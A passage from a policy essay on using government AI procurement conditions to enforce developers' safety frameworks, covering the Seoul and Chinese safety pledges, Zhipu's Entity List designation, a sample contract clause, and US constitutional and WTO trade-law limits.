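| Zhipu, US Entity List, January 2025 | Alleged help to China's military | Seoul and China's | Unanimous vote of a committee | It had signed, and was listed anyway |
| xAI, blocks in three Asian countries, January 2026 | Sexual images of real people | Seoul | Promised safeguards | It had signed, and was blocked anyway |
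| Anthropic, Pentagon designations, March 2026 | Refusal of contract terms | Seoul | Unclear, perhaps new contract wording | It had signed, and was excluded anyway |

### Who signed which pledge

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Anthropic, xAI and Zhipu among the 16 original signatories, but not DeepSeek. The government added more signatories in February 2025, but that November the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, still recorded DeepSeek and Alibaba as non-signatories.

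DeepSeek signed the Chinese pledge. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, names it as one of 17 companies that joined. The list in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) instead includes "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research Co.", which is almost certainly a literal translation of DeepSeek's Chinese name.

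The Chinese signatories promised to have experts attack their models before release, to protect users' data and to take "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". Singer found that some of the wording matches the Seoul text. But the Seoul commitments centre on thresholds that a model must not cross, whereas the Chinese signatories need only define "realistic safety risk baselines" and aren't obliged to withhold a model. In July 2025 the organisers published a broader version that added frontier risks, and said they would implement it through disclosure and testing, according to Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025).

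Volcano Engine, the cloud company that received Korean users' prompts from DeepSeek, signed the same Chinese pledge as DeepSeek. One of its six commitments concerns user privacy, yet the transfers ended only after a Korean regulator began investigating.

### Zhipu on the Entity List

The US Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine related companies to the Entity List on 16 January 2025, less than eight months after Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments. In a one-sentence explanation in the Federal Register (2025), the department said the companies advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". The explanation does not mention safety testing or pledges.

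The listing is an export control, not a purchasing ban. Anyone sending goods, software or technology covered by US export rules to Zhipu needs a licence, which officials will refuse by default. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and that it already had the core technology it needed, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. The company has kept up since then, releasing the open-weight model that American government scientists now consider the most capable at cyber operations. It might have done even better with easier access to American chips.

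A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, can add a company to the list by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. The rule that listed Zhipu also removed three Indian nuclear organisations, which the committee said would help the United States and India cooperate on energy. Even an excellent safety framework from Zhipu would not offer a similar diplomatic benefit.

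The department may have been right about the military work, and a safety pledge shouldn't shield a company from such a finding. But Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign in Seoul, although the organisers had approached others. An American official trying to recruit Alibaba now would struggle to name anything Zhipu gained by signing.

### What a deliberate penalty would need

Officials would first need a pledge precise enough to check. The Seoul text says it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but each company picks its own thresholds. According to AGORA's copy, the text also says companies' approaches "may evolve", provided they explain the changes publicly. A company can therefore weaken its framework considerably without breaking the pledge.

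The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes firmer requirements for developers' frameworks in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). Each framework would have to state how the developer tests for a given risk, why those tests are good enough, which results would make it act and when it would notify the government. A federal regulator would set the minimum and could never accept a lower margin of safety than before. State laws and bills in places such as California and New York already focus on published frameworks, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, so developers would have a starting point.

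Someone other than the developer then has to judge compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation separates checking whether a developer follows its framework from checking whether the framework is adequate. A company that promised to run one easy test, and ran it, would pass the first check even though its framework was worthless. The group would eventually let accredited private firms help check compliance, but would always have the government judge whether frameworks are adequate.

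There is not yet a healthy market of firms that could judge whether AI developers keep their safety pledges. Royall (2025) notes in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* that governments can rely on accredited laboratories when they buy other regulated products, but that AI has no equivalent. The obvious body to do this in the United States is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026. But its budget is only $15 million, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*.

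The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which CAISI would evaluate every frontier model, but a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The rule would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish evaluations on time. The institute suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, a government assessor could be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

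Whoever judges a developer also needs to be independent of the agency buying from it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed in the group's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) that reviewers step aside if their agency is suing a developer or disputing a contract with it. Under such a rule, Pentagon officials could not have judged Claude in March 2026.

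An excluded developer would need written reasons, a list of what to correct and a date for the next decision. South Korea's privacy commission came closest to providing these.

One agency's business is usually too small to change a developer's plans, so several large buyers would have to adopt the condition. Buyers sometimes do this without formal coordination. Tillipman's *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) gives the example of Section 508, a federal law that requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Other buyers began asking for the same paperwork, and vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than two versions.

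A standard clause could spread quickly among American states. The Federation of American Scientists studied thousands of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate. Those states could copy a good clause with very little effort, but officials who copy it may not check whether vendors obey it.

The safety condition would also have to cover contractors' products and open weights on other companies' servers. It has to apply to the company that trained the model, even if that company never sees an agency's files, because that company decides whether to test the model for help with biological weapons. By contrast, GSA's new clause passes most duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. FedScoop reported that Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", which is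 sensible for protecting data.

### A sample condition

A purchasing condition along these lines might read:

1. This condition covers any general-purpose model in the product, whoever hosts it and whatever name it carries, if its developer spent at least $100 million on training AI in the past year or the evaluator finds the model about as capable as those developers' models.
2. The developer must publish a framework for biological, chemical and cyber risks. The framework must state which tests the developer runs, which results would make it withhold a model and which safeguards would let it proceed.
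3. The evaluator must confirm each year that the framework meets a published minimum and that the developer follows it. The evaluator may accept tests by another government's institute.
4. The developer must report any change to its framework within 30 days. If the new framework falls below the minimum, the developer has 90 days to correct it.
5. Agencies may not buy a model whose developer fails these requirements. The evaluator must give written reasons and a list of corrections, and must decide again within 60 days of a request. Agencies must readmit the developer once it passes.
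6. A developer can meet this condition without signing a safety pledge, and signing one does not by itself meet it.

Suppose a signatory promises to withhold any model that scores above a stated level on a test of how much it can help with biological weapons. CAISI repeats the test, reads the company's internal records and finds that the company delayed one model by six weeks after a bad result, so the company passes. If CAISI were too busy to finish its review, agencies would have to wait for the model or buy it unchecked, and the condition would need a rule for this. A short provisional approval would be the practical answer, but it would reopen the gap that the Institute for Security and Technology describes.

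A second signatory passes in the first year, then replaces its promise to withhold a dangerous model with a promise to "consider" a delay. It explains the change on its website, which may satisfy the Seoul commitments. But the company would fail the sample condition, because it no longer states in its framework which results would stop a release. Agencies would stop buying the model after 90 days unless the company restored a firm threshold.

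The decision is harder if this company had promised far more than the minimum and then reduced its commitments to that level. The sample condition would not exclude it. Punishing the company would discourage other developers from promising more than the minimum, but leaving it eligible means the public loses a protection it had. To address this, Americans for Responsible Innovation would let the regulator raise the minimum for everyone once one developer has shown that a stronger measure is feasible.

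The third developer dislikes pledges and has signed none, but it also passes because it publishes an equally good framework and lets CAISI check it. The condition therefore penalises developers for lacking safeguards rather than for not signing a pledge. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules similarly spared countries that met its limits without joining.

DeepSeek could in principle become this third developer, but it would still face the Homeland Security order. That order rests mainly on Chinese access to data, so passing a test for biological weapons would not lift it. Washington would also have to add a way out of the security order before a Chinese developer had much reason to take the tests. If DeepSeek refused to take part, an American cloud company could not pass the tests on its behalf, so agencies would also lose the version of the model hosted by that company.

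### What American law allows

The US government could not easily enforce such a condition through its security statutes. To exclude a company under the supply chain act or Section 3252, officials must find a supply chain risk, and failing to sign a safety pledge isn't one. The D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate" in the Anthropic case might cover some safety problems, but a developer that skips its tests hasn't obviously manipulated anything. A security order would be easier to defend if it were based on a test of a particular product, for example one showing that strangers can easily hijack it.

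An ordinary contract requirement avoids that difficulty. An agency can specify the safeguards its own work needs, provided it doesn't restrict competition more than necessary. Congress could write the condition into law for all agencies.

Making companies sign a pledge could also violate the First Amendment. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not make health groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive money to fight HIV. A developer might likewise object to having to endorse the government's view of AI risk. Its objection to the sample condition would be weaker, because that condition requires tests and safeguards.

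American states face a further limit because federal law can override their purchasing rules. Three Supreme Court cases show roughly how far a state can go.

Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labour law three times within five years. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that the state was using its purchases to add its own punishment to the remedies Congress had already created. A state that refused to buy from a developer because of how the company tested a model sold elsewhere would be doing something similar.

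In the *Boston Harbor* case (1993), by contrast, the Court allowed a Massachusetts water authority to require contractors cleaning up the harbour to accept a labour agreement for that project. The Court reasoned that the authority was acting as a private owner might, trying to get its own project finished without strikes. On the same reasoning, California could require good safeguards in a chatbot for its tax office.

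The sample condition falls between the two cases because it starts from a product that the government buys but also covers the developer's general practices. A state would be safer if it asked only about the models it was buying. *Gould* also depended on an existing federal law, and Congress does not appear to have passed one on frontier AI safety. Under the plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, states could still go beyond the federal minimum, but a law that reserved the subject for the federal government could end state conditions altogether.

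*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) concerned foreign policy. Massachusetts had penalised bidders that did business with Burma, and Congress soon afterwards passed its own sanctions, which the president could tighten or relax. The Court held that the state law interfered with that flexibility. A state condition aimed at Chinese developers could interfere in the same way wherever Congress has left relations with China to the president. A condition that applied the same tests to developers from every country would be much easier to defend.

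### The procurement agreement

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement binds the United States, the European Union, Britain, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and others. For the purchases it covers, members may not discriminate against one another's suppliers and may set only the bidding conditions that are essential to show a supplier can do the work. China has negotiated for years to join but does not appear to have done so, which would leave DeepSeek and Zhipu without this protection.

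A French developer such as Mistral would have it. If Washington excluded a French company solely because it hadn't signed an American pledge, France could complain through the EU that a signature has little to do with whether a model can sort tax forms. (Mistral itself signed in Seoul.)

The agreement has a security exception for arms and for purchases "indispensable for national security or for national defence purposes". That exception would probably protect a safety condition for a model used in air defence, but it would be hard to apply to a chatbot that answers questions about pensions. A separate exception allows measures necessary to protect public safety, life or health if they are not disguised discrimination. The sample condition has a fair chance of qualifying under this second exception, because a foreign developer can pass the same tests and can ask the evaluator to accept results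 from its own government's institute.

### The debate over governing by contract

Carson's letter contains the most direct proposal to use government purchasing to promote safety. In May 2026, he asked President Trump to make federal contracts conditional on completing an evaluation before release and "receiving a greenlight". He said the administration could do this immediately, while Congress worked on a permanent regulator with the power to impose penalties.

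Tillipman expects something similar to happen whether or not anyone announces it. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before other trusted partners get them. The order says it creates no licensing regime, but an agency could give bidders a better score for taking part and later require it. FedRAMP, the security review for cloud services, began as guidance from the budget office, became a practical requirement for selling to agencies and was eventually written into law.

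She has argued for more central testing, but she objects to the secrecy around it. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered", and officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. She accepts that the test questions must stay secret, since developers would otherwise train their models to pass. But she wants the government to publish its methods and accredit outside assessors, so that a company that loses contracts can understand and challenge the decision.

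Other critics worry about who will interpret the standards. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought GSA's final clause was much better than the drafts, but told FedScoop that an administration with "a certain political agenda" could interpret its duty of accuracy broadly. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation said that parts of the clause could hamper companies that want to sell to the government. A safety condition would draw both complaints, especially if it used words such as "responsible" without specifying a test for them.

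Third Way, a centrist think tank, calls for mandatory checks on the most powerful models, and a model that failed could not be released to anyone. This would be better than a purchasing condition at stopping a dangerous release, because a developer that loses government contracts can still sell to the public. But it would need new legislation, whereas agencies could start writing contract terms now.

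### Would it entrench the largest developers?

Testing and record-keeping cost a small developer proportionately more than they cost OpenAI. Carson would therefore cover only companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing for frontier training or earn at least $500 million a year from AI.

Spending thresholds spare start-ups but can miss capable models that cost little to train. One example is DeepSeek's R1. Grogan repeats the widely reported figure of under $6 million for training it, though that figure may leave out a lot of research, and DeepSeek's total spending could be far higher. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that computing power is an imperfect measure and wants the definition to eventually be based on capabilities.

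Under the sample condition, the evaluator can add a cheap but capable model. A small developer with such a model would bear the full cost of compliance, so the government should probably pay for the tests. The largest companies would still have some advantage because, as Tillipman notes about the June order, the companies that take part in the discussions help write the terms.

### Would developers just sign and carry on?

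In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded xAI's safety framework as published and "substantially implemented", a rating that relied on the company's own survey response. Within weeks people were using Grok to edit photos of strangers to remove their clothes. Those images may fall outside the severe risks that the Seoul commitments cover, so they don't prove that xAI broke its pledge, but they are a good reason not to let a company assess its own compliance.

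Under the sample condition, a developer gets no credit for just signing a pledge, which answers most of this objection. The condition can't fully prevent a developer from preparing a model for the test, so evaluators would have to change their questions often and inspect the company's records as well as its model.

### Would other countries retaliate?

American chatbots are already officially unavailable in China, so Beijing could do little more to exclude them. It could instead restrict other American products, or require foreign companies to sign the Chinese commitments before selling to Chinese state firms. If the EU then added its own condition, a developer might have to pass three sets of tests to keep its customers.

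Mutual recognition would reduce that burden. Singer's comparison suggests some common ground, since both the Seoul and Chinese pledges call for experts to attack a model before its release. Washington would probably not trust a certificate from a Chinese state think tank, and Beijing would probably not trust one from CAISI. They wouldn't need to if the model's weights were open, because each government could download the model and test it. Hosted models would be much harder to check, because the developer would have to give a rival government access before release.

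### Governments that want fewer limits

The most serious objection is that the government may not want the safeguards. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for keeping two limits, and GSA's first draft would have banned refusals based on a vendor's own policies. According to Tillipman, a presidential memorandum issued within days of the June order tells defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its AI policies. The memorandum also covers subcontractors. If officials built a system to enforce safety conditions through contracts, their successors could use it to make companies remove safeguards.

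A government can also avoid developers' limits by using a free open-weight model. If every signatory insisted on the same restrictions, a defence ministry might adapt such a model, and its own staff would then decide which safeguards to keep.

A narrow condition has a better chance of surviving, because a general who wants to use Claude to choose targets has no reason to want a public chatbot that helps terrorists grow a pathogen. The sample condition covers testing and release, and does not restrict what a military customer may do with a model. It would need an exception for government versions such as Claude Gov, though the developer would still have to test them.

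Congress could partly protect the condition from a change of president by putting it in a statute and having an independent evaluator judge compliance. But the plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and an administration that disliked the results could leave the evaluator short of staff long before then.
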